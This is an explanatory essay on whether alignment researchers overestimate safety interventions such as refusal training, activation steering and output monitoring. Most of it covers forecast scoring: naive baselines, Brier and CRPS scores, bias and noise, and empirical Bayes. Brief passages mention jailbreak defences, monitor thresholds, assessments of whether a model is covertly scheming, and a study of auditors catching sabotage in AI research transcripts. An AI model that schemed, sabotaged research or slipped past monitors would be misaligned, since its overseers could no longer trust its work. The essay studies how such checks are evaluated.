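# Do alignment researchers overestimate how well their safety interventions work?

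## Safety interventions, forecasts and naive baselines

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend and keep them from causing serious harm. Much of its practical work goes into safety interventions, which are things developers do to a model, or build around it, to make harmful behaviour rarer or easier to catch. They may train a chatbot to refuse requests for weapon designs, adjust its internal signals while it runs, or have a second program flag harmful output. Researchers have to guess how well a new intervention will work before working on it for weeks. Funders make similar guesses when they award money, and so do companies when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

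Those guesses can be tested for both bias and accuracy. The test for bias is whether, averaged over many interventions, researchers forecast larger effects than the interventions turn out to have. The test for accuracy is whether their forecasts land closer to the truth than a naive baseline, which is a prediction from a simple rule that uses no knowledge of the particular intervention, such as "it will have no effect". Over-optimistic forecasts can still be worth consulting. If an intervention cuts harmful answers by 10 percentage points and researchers forecast a cut of 15, their forecast is 5 points too high but still beats the no-effect rule, which misses by 10. Forecasts can also be unbiased on average but no help with any single decision. Suppose two interventions each cut harmful answers by 2 points, and researchers forecast a 12-point cut for one and an 8-point rise for the other.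 Their average is exactly right, but each forecast misses by 10 points, while the no-effect rule misses by 2.

### Effects and baselines

An effect size is the change that an intervention causes compared with a control condition, which for an AI model is usually the same model without the intervention. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) defines the effect of a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards) as the share of attacks that succeed on the undefended model minus the share that succeed on the defended one. If 40 attacks in 100 succeed without the defence and 25 with it, the effect size is 15 percentage points. This is also a 38% relative reduction, so a forecast is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies the units.

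Two naive baselines matter most here. The zero baseline predicts no effect, every time. The reference-class baseline predicts the average effect of similar interventions that researchers tested before, which takes a little more work, because somebody has to decide what counts as similar and find out about the attempts that failed. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, used close relatives of both. Their benchmark asks whether training a model on a given dataset will make some failure, such as deception or flattery, meaningfully more common. One of their baselines always answers no. Another gives each failure the rate at which it appeared in earlier training runs. Only about 22% of the test cases turned out badly, so the rule that always answers no is right about 78% of the time. A forecaster who boasted of 75% accuracy on those questions would be doing worse than a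 rule that has never seen the data. (The benchmark scores language models, and what they predict is harm from training data, so it is no test of alignment researchers.)

Comparing forecasters only with other people can hide a failure to beat naive baselines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a large tournament about existential risks. On short-run questions, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) did far better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat simple algorithms.

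In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of a controlled trial. The trial tested whether language models would help novices complete three laboratory tasks, compared with using the internet alone. The median forecasts were that 12% would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with language models as well, an implied effect of 15 percentage points. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The naive baseline, which predicts no effect, missed the observed difference by 1.4 points, while the forecasters missed it by about 16. The forecasters were too optimistic about the technology, but they overestimated a danger from AI rather than a safeguard against it.

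Anyone forecasting the effect of a safety intervention also needs to know which test will measure it. A held-out test uses models, prompts or situations that nobody used to develop the intervention. Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models in their collection and a set of training datasets, so that a forecaster had to make predictions for a new model and new data at once. This matters for safety because a model can refuse every harmful prompt its developers thought of and still comply with one they didn't. A forecast of a 15-point effect might be right on the developers' own prompts but much too high on a held-out test.

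### Refusal training, steering and monitoring

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a common method, learning from feedback, in which people judge the model's answers, a separate "reward model" learns to imitate their judgments, and further training pushes the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, harmful answers become less likely. In a variant, another AI supplies the judgments by applying a written set of principles. The method depends on raters recognising good behaviour and on the reward model reflecting what they prefer. Researchers usually report the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with, or the attack success rate when the requests are jailbreaks.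 A model that refused everything would score perfectly on either measure, so researchers also need to report how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it runs. Dung and Mai's example is representation engineering. Researchers give the model material that involves a concept such as honesty, record the activations, and look for a direction in them that tracks the concept. They can then add that direction to the activations, or subtract it, as the model writes its answer. This takes little or no retraining, but it may fail if the model has no stable internal representation of the behaviour. Researchers usually measure the change in a target behaviour, for example by comparing how often the model flatters the user with and without steering. The size of that change depends on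 the strength of the steering, so a forecaster needs to know the strength used.

Monitoring does not change the model. A second model, or a simpler classifier, reads the model's outputs, written reasoning or activations and gives each one a suspicion score. Any score above a threshold raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more bad behaviour but also flags more innocent behaviour, so a detection rate alone is not very informative. A more useful measure is the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmful cases the monitor catches when it flags, say, 1% of harmless ones. A monitor that flagged 1% of cases at random would catch 1% of the harmful ones, so at that false-alarm rate the zero baseline, meaning no effect, is a detection rate of 1%.

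Companies already rely on some of these interventions. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) describes five current practices against misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups: post-training techniques (which include refusal training), monitoring, filtering of training data, access controls, and evaluations before release.

### Where the forecasts enter decisions

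Researchers write down few of these forecasts. When they pick one project over another, they are implicitly guessing what each would find. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) treats a related skill as part of "research taste", which it measures by computing time: someone who reaches the same result as an expert with half the computing time has twice the expert's taste. Predicting outcomes correctly can save computing time because researchers can often skip experiments whose results they can predict.

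To choose well among similar projects, a researcher only needs to rank them in the right order. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the value of good ranking. Let R² be the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common. Under a simple Gaussian model, a forecaster's top-ranked idea delivers on average √R² of the gain of the best idea available, with both gains measured from the average idea. At an R² of 0.25, the top-ranked idea delivers half of the possible gain on average. Doubling every forecast changes neither R² nor the ranking, so uniform over-optimism would do little damage when a laboratory chooses between two steering methods.

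Overestimating an intervention does damage when the alternative is a different kind of measure. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) cites an experiment in which policymakers gave less support to a carbon tax when they could also choose a "nudge", a light-touch change in how people face a decision. Accurate information about how little the nudge achieved shifted support back to the tax. An AI company might similarly delay tighter access controls because it expects too much from refusal training, although nobody seems to have tested this.

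Funders also have to compare unlike things, and opinions about what works inform advice on where effort should go. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Respondents did not think the field was on track to solve alignment, and *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* treats this as a reason to pursue additional approaches. The respondents were judging the effectiveness of a whole portfolio, and their judgment does not include an effect size.

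The most consequential forecasts are part of arguments that a model is safe to release. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the end product an "overall safety assessment", which is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Scheming, as the paper uses the term, means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment may be a formal safety case, a risk report, a body of experiments or one person's judgement. A company can also make one implicitly by surveying its research staff, and the paper's example is the staff survey in Anthropic's published safety document for Claude Opus 4.6.

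Researchers assess safety interventions with proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internals, and experiments on models deliberately made to misbehave. They do this because nobody can safely place an advanced model where it could do serious harm just to see what happens. Someone then has to judge how far each result carries over to the real case, in effect forecasting how well the intervention will work in a setting that no one has tested.

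Bowkis and colleagues see a separate source of error in how results are combined. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. Treated as independent evidence, the papers make scheming look very unlikely. But if all ten assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do, an error in that theory could undermine them all, so the true risk is much higher than the number of papers suggests. The overall assessment could be badly overconfident even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

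Dung and Mai quantify the equivalent problem for safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.0000000001. If their failures are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, and nine of the ten add no protection. The estimated risk can therefore differ by a factor of a billion depending on the assumed correlation. Over-optimism about each safeguard also compounds, even when failures are independent. If a team believes that each of three independent safeguards fails 10% of the time but the true rate is 20%, it will estimate the chance of joint failure at 0.1% when it is 0.8%, which is too low by a factor of eight.

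Bowkis and colleagues give an argument but no measurements. Their main concern is a future in which AI agents do most alignment research, but they expect human researchers to make these errors too. They point out that in most sciences later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone notices the error. This applies less to interventions on today's models, which other researchers can re-test with little effort, and they grant that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. Anybody can score forecasts about current models, and a forecaster's record on them is some imperfect evidence of how far to trust their judgement where no test is possible.

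### How much direct evidence exists

A search of preprints, web pages and news in December 2026 found no study that has scored alignment researchers' effect-size forecasts against a baseline of zero effect. The closest evidence comes from *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), in which three or four researchers predicted the main findings of each of six experiments in advance. On average, 39.8% of their answers were fully right, 27.6% were partly right and 32.6% were wrong. These grades suggest that the results were hard to predict, but they don't show whether the errors were overestimates or underestimates, or how well a forecast of "no effect" would have done on the same questions.

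The alignment researchers who responded to the 2024 survey accurately predicted how their colleagues as a group rated the promise of various research directions. They could still be wrong about what their field's methods achieve.

Biosecurity has some forecasts of how well safeguards work. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of skill, such as matching expert teams at troubleshooting virology experiments. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, the experts' median forecast fell back close to 0.3%, which implies that these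 measures together would remove nearly all of the added risk. This forecast will be very hard to score, because one year's outcome can barely distinguish a 0.3% risk from a 1.5% risk. Behavioural science offers a clearer test. Bowen compared experts' forecasts in three sets of field experiments with a baseline that assumed no effect, and the baseline was more accurate in all three.

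## Scoring a forecast against a naive baseline

An evaluator needs a numerical score for each miss before calling a no-effect rule more accurate than a group of experts. For effect sizes, Bowen used squared error, which is the difference between the forecast and the true effect, multiplied by itself. Lower scores are better. A forecast that misses by 5 percentage points scores 25, and one that misses by 10 scores 100. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so one miss of 10 points counts as much as four misses of 5.

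### Scoring rules and honest answers

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a new steering method will cut flattery by at least 10 points, forecasters give a probability. The usual score is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

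The Brier score rewards people for stating what they believe. Suppose a researcher thinks the steering method has a 70% chance of success. If they forecast p, their expected score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which simplifies to (p − 0.7)² + 0.21. Forecasting 70% gives 0.21, and any other forecast gives a higher, and therefore worse, score. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can improve their expected score by misreporting their belief, and strictly proper if every misreport makes it worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with being the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit.

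Many natural-looking rules fail this test. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the example of absolute error, the distance between p and y. The same researcher's expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest when p is 100%, so the best strategy is to claim certainty. This would be a serious flaw in a study of over-optimism, because the scoring itself would give researchers a reason to exaggerate.

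Forecasters can also give a whole range of possible effects with a probability for each. The standard score for this is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the effect is x or less, and the second term is 1 if the actual effect y is x or less, and 0 otherwise. The CRPS computes a Brier score for the question "will the effect be at or below this?" at every possible threshold and adds up the scores. Suppose a researcher gives even odds to an effect of 0 and an effect of 20 points, and the actual effect is 10. At every threshold between 0 and 20 the forecast probability is 0.5, so each Brier score is 0.25, and the total over 20 points is 5. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error, so a flat forecast of zero scores 10. An evaluator can therefore compare an expert's full distribution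 with a one-number baseline on the same scale.

Forecasters who give only one number need to know which summary of their beliefs to report. Suppose a researcher thinks an intervention has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of cutting harm by 20 points. The mean of those beliefs is 8 and the median is 0. Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that squared error rewards giving the mean and absolute error rewards giving the median. Asking for a "best guess" without naming the score is therefore ambiguous.

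Gneiting's simulation shows that the choice of error measure can change which forecaster wins. He had three imaginary forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the correct mean. The "pessimist" always said 0.05 and the "optimist" always said 5. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61 and the optimist's 22.73. But the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error, 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97, because the price was usually low with occasional spikes, so a guess near zero was usually close. Gneiting then added a forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge and also knew that forecasts would be scored on absolute error. That forecaster had the lowest absolute error of the four, at 0.86.

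The effects of safety interventions could easily be skewed in the same way, with many interventions doing little and a few doing a lot. If so, a study that asked for average effects and scored the answers by absolute error would favor the zero baseline. The simplest fix is to ask forecasters for the mean and score their answers by squared error. Researchers should also choose the scoring rule before the data come in, because even proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this can happen however much data there is.

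### Bias, noise and comparative risk

Bowen defines three terms that are useful here. Bias is the average of forecast minus true effect across forecasters and interventions. Risk is the expected score. Comparative risk is the forecasters' risk minus the baseline's, so a positive number means the baseline did better.

Risk under squared error has two parts. Take one intervention with true effect μ, and let m be the average of all the forecasts for it. Any single forecast X misses by (m − μ) + (X − m), meaning the group's shared error plus that person's distance from the group. Square this and average over forecasters. The cross term drops out because distances from an average sum to zero, which leaves

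expected squared error = (m − μ)² + variance of the forecasts

or bias squared plus noise. Suppose the true effect is 10 points and two researchers forecast 12 and 18. Their squared errors are 4 and 64, with an average of 34. The group's average forecast is 15, so the bias is 5 and its square is 25. The remaining 9 is noise.

If the evaluator had scored the average forecast of 15, the score would have been 25. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) derives the general result that a group's average forecast scores better than its typical member by exactly the amount of disagreement in the group. Adding people reduces noise, but it doesn't reduce bias if they all lean the same way. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) models a panel of judges whose leanings are correlated. A panel of k judges with correlation ρ removes bias as well as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent judges would.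 Twelve judges trained so alike that ρ is 0.9 therefore remove bias only as well as 1.1 independent judges. Averaging still cuts their noise to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel looks far more precise than a single judge but is almost as biased.

The result therefore depends on whether a study scores individuals or the group. Bowen's risk is an average over individual forecasters, so their noise worsens the score, whereas a fixed rule like "no effect" has no noise. The comparison for the laboratory-skills trial in the previous section used median forecasts, which is more favorable to the forecasters. Both methods are legitimate, and a company can use individual scores to judge how much to trust the one researcher it happens to ask and group scores to judge how much to trust a survey.

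### The doubling rule

If we ignore noise for now, experts do worse than the zero baseline only when they forecast more than twice the true effect or get its direction wrong. Suppose they forecast k times the true effect μ, where k is the inflation factor. Their squared error is (kμ − μ)², or (k − 1)²μ², and the zero baseline's is μ². Their error is larger only if (k − 1)² is greater than 1, which happens when k is above 2 or below 0.

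For an intervention that cuts harm by 10 points, then, every forecast between 0 and 20 beats the zero baseline. A researcher who says 19 has nearly doubled the effect and still wins, 81 to 100. (For a single intervention the rule holds under absolute error too, since it only compares two distances.)

Noise in the forecasts makes the zero baseline harder to beat. If the noise has variance σ², forecasters lose to the baseline whenever (k − 1)²μ² + σ² exceeds μ². Suppose the true effect is 6 points and individual forecasts are unbiased but have a standard deviation of 8. Their risk is 64 and the baseline's is 36, so they lose. The average of four such forecasts, if their errors are independent, has a risk of 16 and beats the baseline. Losing to the baseline therefore doesn't prove over-optimism unless the evaluator has measured bias separately.

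When the outcome is a rate, no overestimate can score worse than the zero baseline if the technique removes more than half of the harm. For example, if a model gives harmful answers 40% of the time without an intervention, the largest cut anyone can forecast is 40 percentage points. If a technique actually cuts the rate by 25 points, that forecast misses by 15, while the zero baseline misses by 25. In general, if harm occurs at rate h and the technique reduces it by μ, where μ is more than half of h, the largest possible forecast misses by h − μ, which is always less than μ. This applies to each person's forecast separately, so it also holds when there is noise among forecasters.

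A baseline that predicts zero effect can therefore expose over-optimism only when the true effect is small. If a technique reduces misbehavior by 2 percentage points, a forecast of 5 scores worse than the baseline. If a technique removes most of the harm, no overestimate can score worse than the baseline, so experts who beat it have shown only that they knew the technique did something. The cut-off depends on how often the model misbehaves without the technique. For a model that misbehaves 4% of the time, overestimates can't lose to the baseline if the technique removes more than 2 points.

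### Which baseline is fair

The zero baseline is fair when similar interventions usually have little effect, or when the decision is whether to intervene at all. It needs no data, and nobody can tune it to beat the forecast. If most similar interventions work well, it is too easy to beat, and the evaluator should use a stronger baseline.

A natural next baseline is a reference-class average. The equivalent in meteorology is the "climatological forecast", which predicts from the overall record of outcomes and ignores current conditions. The benchmark from Chen and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. On their test cases, always answering "no" earns a Brier score of 0.223 and always answering "50%" earns 0.25. The failures had appeared about 25% of the time in the training runs, and a rule that gave 25% for every test case would score about 0.174. One of the language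 models that Chen and colleagues trained for the task, which reasoned before answering, scored 0.177. It looks skilled compared with the first two rules, but it does slightly worse than the 25% rule.

Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, warn that averages taken from the literature tend to be too high, because studies with statistically significant results are more likely to be published. A reference-class baseline built from published successes would be inflated too, and so easier for experts to beat. A fair baseline must also use only information available before the forecasts. One of Bowen's comparisons, a regression for predicting whether psychology studies would replicate, used replication results that the psychologists had not seen, which he concedes was unfair.

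When forecasters have read a paper about the technique and must predict a re-test, the evaluator can use the published effect multiplied by a fixed fraction as the baseline. One possible fraction is 40%, based on the 2026 replication project *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, where the median effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. If a paper reported a 20-point cut in harm, the baseline forecast would be an 8-point cut.

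Gelman and colleagues reach a harsher discount by a different method. They start with the effect a treatment has when it works as intended, halve it because real conditions vary, and halve it again because they assume half of people don't respond at all. This leaves a quarter of the effect, or 5 points in the example. For marketing, they assume that 90% of people ignore the intervention, which leaves a twentieth. Neither fraction is based on AI data. Some harmful prompts probably give a steering method nothing to act on, much as some patients don't take their pills, but the right discount for safety techniques has to come from re-tests of those techniques. The replication project re-tested only positive results, so part of the drop it found was to be expected, and an evaluator who picks striking safety papers to re-test should expect a similar drop.

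Another naive baseline is that the technique works no better than a plain prompt. Suppose an elaborate steering method cuts harmful answers by 12 points, but adding a sentence that asks the model to behave well cuts them by 10. Compared with an untreated model, an expert forecast of a 15-point cut misses by 3, and a forecast of zero misses by 12. But steering adds only 2 points to what the prompt achieves. The expert's forecast implies it would add 5, so it is off by 3, while a forecast of no added benefit is off by 2. This baseline is fair whenever the technique takes much more work or compute than a prompt, and it requires an experiment with a third group in which the model gets only the prompt.

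The baseline "no change from today's record" suits questions about where things will stand at a future date, not questions about the effect of a particular intervention. If the best defence on a benchmark now lets through 20% of attacks, this baseline predicts that the best defence next December will also let through 20%. It is a reasonable test of a forecast over a few months. Over several years it is easy to beat, because a record can only improve and so the baseline can only err by being too pessimistic.

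When an evaluator has five baselines to choose from, one may well beat the experts by luck. The evaluator should therefore name the main baseline before seeing any results.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 40% of the time. Three techniques cut this by 30, 6 and 1 percentage points, while experts forecast cuts of 36, 15 and 10. These are group averages, so we can ignore noise. Similar techniques tested earlier had an average effect of 12 points, so the reference-class forecast is 12 points for each technique. The table shows the squared errors.

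| True cut | Expert forecast | Inflation factor | Experts' error | Zero baseline's error | Reference-class error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 36 | 1.2 | 36 | 900 | 324 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.5 | 81 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 81 | 1 | 121 |
| Mean: 12.3 | 20.3 | | 66 | 312 | 160 |

The experts overestimate all three techniques, by 8 points on average, but still have by far the lowest mean squared error. Their comparative risk against the zero baseline is 66 − 312, or −246. The zero baseline is closer on two of the three techniques, the two where the inflation factor is above 2. Whether the experts beat the baseline therefore depends on whether we compare mean squared errors or count the techniques on which each is closer.

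The experts win because of the 30-point technique, which accounts for 900 of the zero baseline's 937 points of squared error. They could not have lost to the baseline on this technique by overestimating, because it removes more than half of the harm. Without it, the zero baseline wins, with a mean squared error of 18.5 against the experts' 81. With it, the experts would still be slightly ahead if the pool contained ten techniques that each achieved 1 point against a forecast of 10, and would fall behind only if it contained an eleventh.

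A company that already knows about the 30-point technique gains nothing from the experts' success in predicting it. If the company is deciding whether to spend months on the other two techniques, the pooled score is misleading, because for those two it would have done better to assume no effect than to rely on the experts' forecasts.

A single summary of inflation can also mislead. The average of the three inflation factors is about 4.6, while the total forecast divided by the total true effect is about 1.65. The average is much higher because one technique hardly works, so even a modest forecast for it produces a very large ratio. The factor is also undefined when the true effect is zero. Bias in percentage points is more stable, but evaluators should also publish the results for each intervention.

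Pooling can hide strengths as well. The experts ranked the three techniques correctly, which neither naive baseline can do because each gives every technique the same number. Most of the experts' error is also easy to correct. Their mean squared error is 66, of which 64 is the square of their 8-point average bias and 2 comes from the bias differing slightly between techniques. Subtracting 8 from every forecast gives 28, 7 and 2, with a mean squared error of 2. As a general approach, *Partial Information Framework* (2015) recommends removing bias from forecasts before combining them to reduce noise. An evaluator would have to estimate the bias from earlier forecasts and check that it holds for new ones.

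Splitting a pooled score by the interventions' measured effects, and reporting the small effects separately, creates a bias. The interventions that did worst in an experiment include some that were merely unlucky, so their measured effects are too low on average, and good forecasts for them will look too high. Sorting by true effects, as in the table, avoids this problem, as does sorting by type of intervention or size of forecast.

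### When nobody knows the true effect

An experiment only estimates the true effect, and the noise in that estimate can be large compared with the effects at issue. If researchers test the 6-point technique with 200 prompts on the untreated model and a different 200 on the treated one, the standard error of the measured effect is about 4.8 points, so results anywhere from −3 to 15 would be unsurprising. With 5,000 prompts on each side, the standard error falls to about 1 point. Adding prompts is easy, which gives AI experiments an advantage over trials on people, but it doesn't reduce chance differences between training runs or between models.

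Bowen explains how the "plug-in procedure", which treats the measured result as the truth, can produce a false finding of bias. Suppose an intervention's true effect is 5 points and its forecasters average exactly 5, so they have no bias, but the experiment measures 3, with a standard error of 2. An evaluator who compares the forecasts with the result will find a gap of 2 points. If there are 100 forecasters whose answers have a standard deviation of 10, the average forecast has a standard error of 1, and the gap looks statistically significant. With 400 forecasters, the standard error falls to 0.5, and the gap is four times as large. Adding forecasters makes the evaluator more certain of a bias that doesn't exist, because it doesn't reduce the experiment's error. If the evaluator counts both sources of uncertainty, the standard error of the gap with 100 forecasters is about 2.2, and the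 gap is not statistically significant.

Chance can just as easily make a measured effect too high and hide a real bias. These errors tend to cancel over many interventions if they are independent. They don't cancel if all the interventions share one control group, because a chance error in the control result shifts every measured effect in the same direction. Safety experiments often use this design, testing several interventions against the same unmodified model.

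Noise also inflates the scores. If a measured effect has a standard error of 4.8, every forecast's expected squared error rises by 4.8², or about 23. This increase is the same for the experts and the baseline, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021) prove in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* that unbiased measurement noise leaves the expected difference between two forecasters' scores unchanged for a family of scores that includes squared error but not absolute error.

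Suppose, for example, that the true effect is 2 points, and that a skewed experiment gives a result of 0 four times in five and 10 one time in five, so it is right on average. An expert who forecasts exactly 2 has an average absolute error of 3.2 against those results, while the zero baseline has an error of 2 and so beats a perfect forecast. On squared error, the expert averages 16 and the zero baseline 20, and the difference of 4 is the same as if both were scored against the true effect. This softens Bowen's warning somewhat, because using raw results distorts the level of risk but not the average comparison under squared error, though the evaluator still has to be honest about the uncertainty.

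Meteorologists, whose instruments also err, have developed ways to correct the level. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) compares two. The first, from earlier work by Ferro, adjusts the score using the known size of the measurement noise. For squared error, this means subtracting the noise variance. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses this correction to allow for disagreement between two weather records. The second, Naveau and Bessac's own, averages the ordinary score over the true values that are plausible given the measurement. It gives steadier scores but requires an assumption about how true values are distributed. Bowen's procedure follows the same logic.

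### Bowen's procedure

The procedure begins with empirical Bayes, a method for estimating many effects together. The idea is that an unusually large result is more likely than a typical one to owe something to luck, so the analyst should pull it back towards the average. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) gives the standard formula:

estimated true effect = (1 − B) × average effect + B × measured effect, where B = τ²/(τ² + v)

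Here τ² is the variance of the true effects across experiments, and v is the noise variance of the experiment whose effect is being estimated. Suppose a set of interventions has an average effect of 4 points, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 3. One intervention shows an effect of 14 points in an experiment with a standard error of 4. Then B is 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36, and the estimate of its true effect is 7.6 points. If the standard error were 1, B would be 0.9 and the estimate would be 13.

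The analyst can estimate τ² without observing any true effect. The spread of the measured results comes from real differences plus noise, and the experiments' standard errors show how much of it is noise. Hull and Kolesár work through this in *Shrink Responsibly* (2026), using the effects of schools on test scores in a North Carolina district. The average standard error was 43% as large as the spread of the estimates for elementary schools and 23% for middle schools, so shrinkage mattered more for the elementary schools.

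For each intervention, empirical Bayes gives a best estimate and a range of plausible true effects, called a posterior distribution. Bowen then estimates the probability that the experts are more accurate than a baseline, as follows.

1. Draw one plausible set of true effects from the posterior distribution. This allows for noise in the experiment.
2. Give each intervention a random weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Some interventions are harder to predict than others, and a study that happened to test different ones might have come out differently.
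3. Give each forecaster a random weight in the same way, since the study might also have recruited different people.
4. For every forecast, subtract the baseline's squared error from the forecaster's, using the true effects drawn in step 1.
5. Take the weighted average of these differences. This is one simulated value of the comparative risk.
6. Repeat many times. The share of simulated values below zero is the estimated probability that the experts beat the baseline.

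The random weights in steps 2 and 3 are a "Bayesian bootstrap", which estimates how much a result depends on the particular sample. Doing it twice guards against the common error of treating every forecast as independent evidence. If 50 researchers each forecast the same 10 interventions, the study has 500 forecasts but far fewer independent pieces of evidence, because nearly all 50 researchers will be wrong about an intervention that fails unexpectedly. Even with thousands of forecasters, a study of three interventions could provide a lot of evidence about those three but very little about safety interventions in general.

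Bowen also scores an "oracle", an imaginary forecaster who makes the best possible prediction from the experimental results. Under squared error, that prediction is the empirical Bayes estimate. Its risk is still above zero, because the results don't determine the true effects exactly. In the example with an average effect of 4 and a standard error of 4, the oracle's risk is 5.76, compared with 9 for a reference-class forecast of 4 and 25 for the zero baseline. The evaluator computes every score from the same posterior distribution, so no set of forecasts can score better than the oracle. The gap between a baseline and the oracle is therefore the most that expert forecasters could have improved on that baseline. In Bowen's nudge studies, the zero baseline scored close to the oracle, so even excellent forecasters could have beaten it only narrowly.

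Hull and Kolesár would probably use empirical Bayes more sparingly. They recommend shrinkage for decisions about many individual cases, such as which schools to reform, but not for summary quantities, which an analyst can estimate directly with fewer assumptions. By that reasoning, average bias and squared-error comparative risk can be estimated directly from the raw results, if the analysis accounts for noise in the experiment. The oracle and each intervention's true effect can't be estimated well that way.

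A study of safety interventions might cover only ten or twenty of them. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that the estimate of τ² is noisy when there are few treatments, and that shrinkage can underrate a treatment that is far better than the rest. Experts who correctly forecast such a success would then look too optimistic. The basic method also makes two assumptions about the effects. The first is that they all come from a common distribution, which is hard to defend if the study mixes refusal training with steering. The second is that the size of an effect is unrelated to how precisely it is measured. Hull and Kolesár show how to relax the second assumption, which could easily fail in AI safety if researchers run bigger tests on the techniques they believe in.

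## How well behavioural scientists predict experiments in their field

Behavioural scientists have predicted the effect sizes of many interventions before seeing the results, and Bowen compared the accuracy of their predictions with that of simple rules. His data come from five earlier studies with 640 forecasters in total. None of the forecasts concerned AI, so the results show how well experts in another applied science predict the effects of interventions. Predicting zero effect for every intervention was more accurate than the experts' forecasts only in the three studies that tested nudges.

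### Gym visits, flu shots and government letters

Two of the three were "megastudies" led by Katherine Milkman, a behavioural scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. A megastudy tests many treatments at the same time in one large group of people and measures the same outcome for all of them, so the treatments can be compared directly (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022, *A guide to megastudies*).

The first study enrolled about 61,000 members of the 24 Hour Fitness chain in a four-week exercise programme. Each member got one of 53 nudges or, in the control group, no further contact. Some nudges were text-message quizzes about how much other Americans exercise, and others paid small rewards for turning up to planned workouts. The researchers asked 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies to forecast the effects, and the average forecast was 2.5 extra gym visits a week. The average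 nudge produced about 0.17 extra visits a week, or one every six weeks, so the inflation factor is about 15. Bowen puts the practitioners' risk at 6.02 and the zero baseline's at 0.03. The practitioners overestimated the effects of all 53 nudges, and every overestimate is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The error is so large that the practitioners may have misunderstood the question. In *Megastudy scepticism*, Collins (2022) reports that people in the control group went to the gym 1.48 times a week, so 2.5 extra visits would mean almost four visits a week. For the four nudges about other people's exercise habits, average forecasts ranged from 2.2 to 2.7 among practitioners, 2.7 to 3.3 among professors and 3.3 to 3.9 among laypeople. These would be sensible guesses at total weekly visits, so some forecasters may have given a total instead of an increase.

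If they all did, subtracting 1.48 from 2.5 leaves a predicted increase of about 1.0, which is still six times the real effect. The squared bias would be about 0.7, far above the zero baseline's 0.03. If they instead gave the number of extra visits over the whole four weeks, they predicted about 0.63 a week, nearly four times the real effect, with a squared bias of about 0.2. The practitioners do worse than the zero baseline on any of these readings. But they could have overestimated the effect by a factor of 15, 6 or 4, so the largest figure isn't reliable.

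Later studies left less room for this mistake. For *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, researchers told 216 laypeople that 5.31% of the control group had been vaccinated, then made them pass a comprehension check before forecasting. Seventeen failed it. (The answer format can also matter: DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, found that people give higher forecasts when a slider covers a wider range.)

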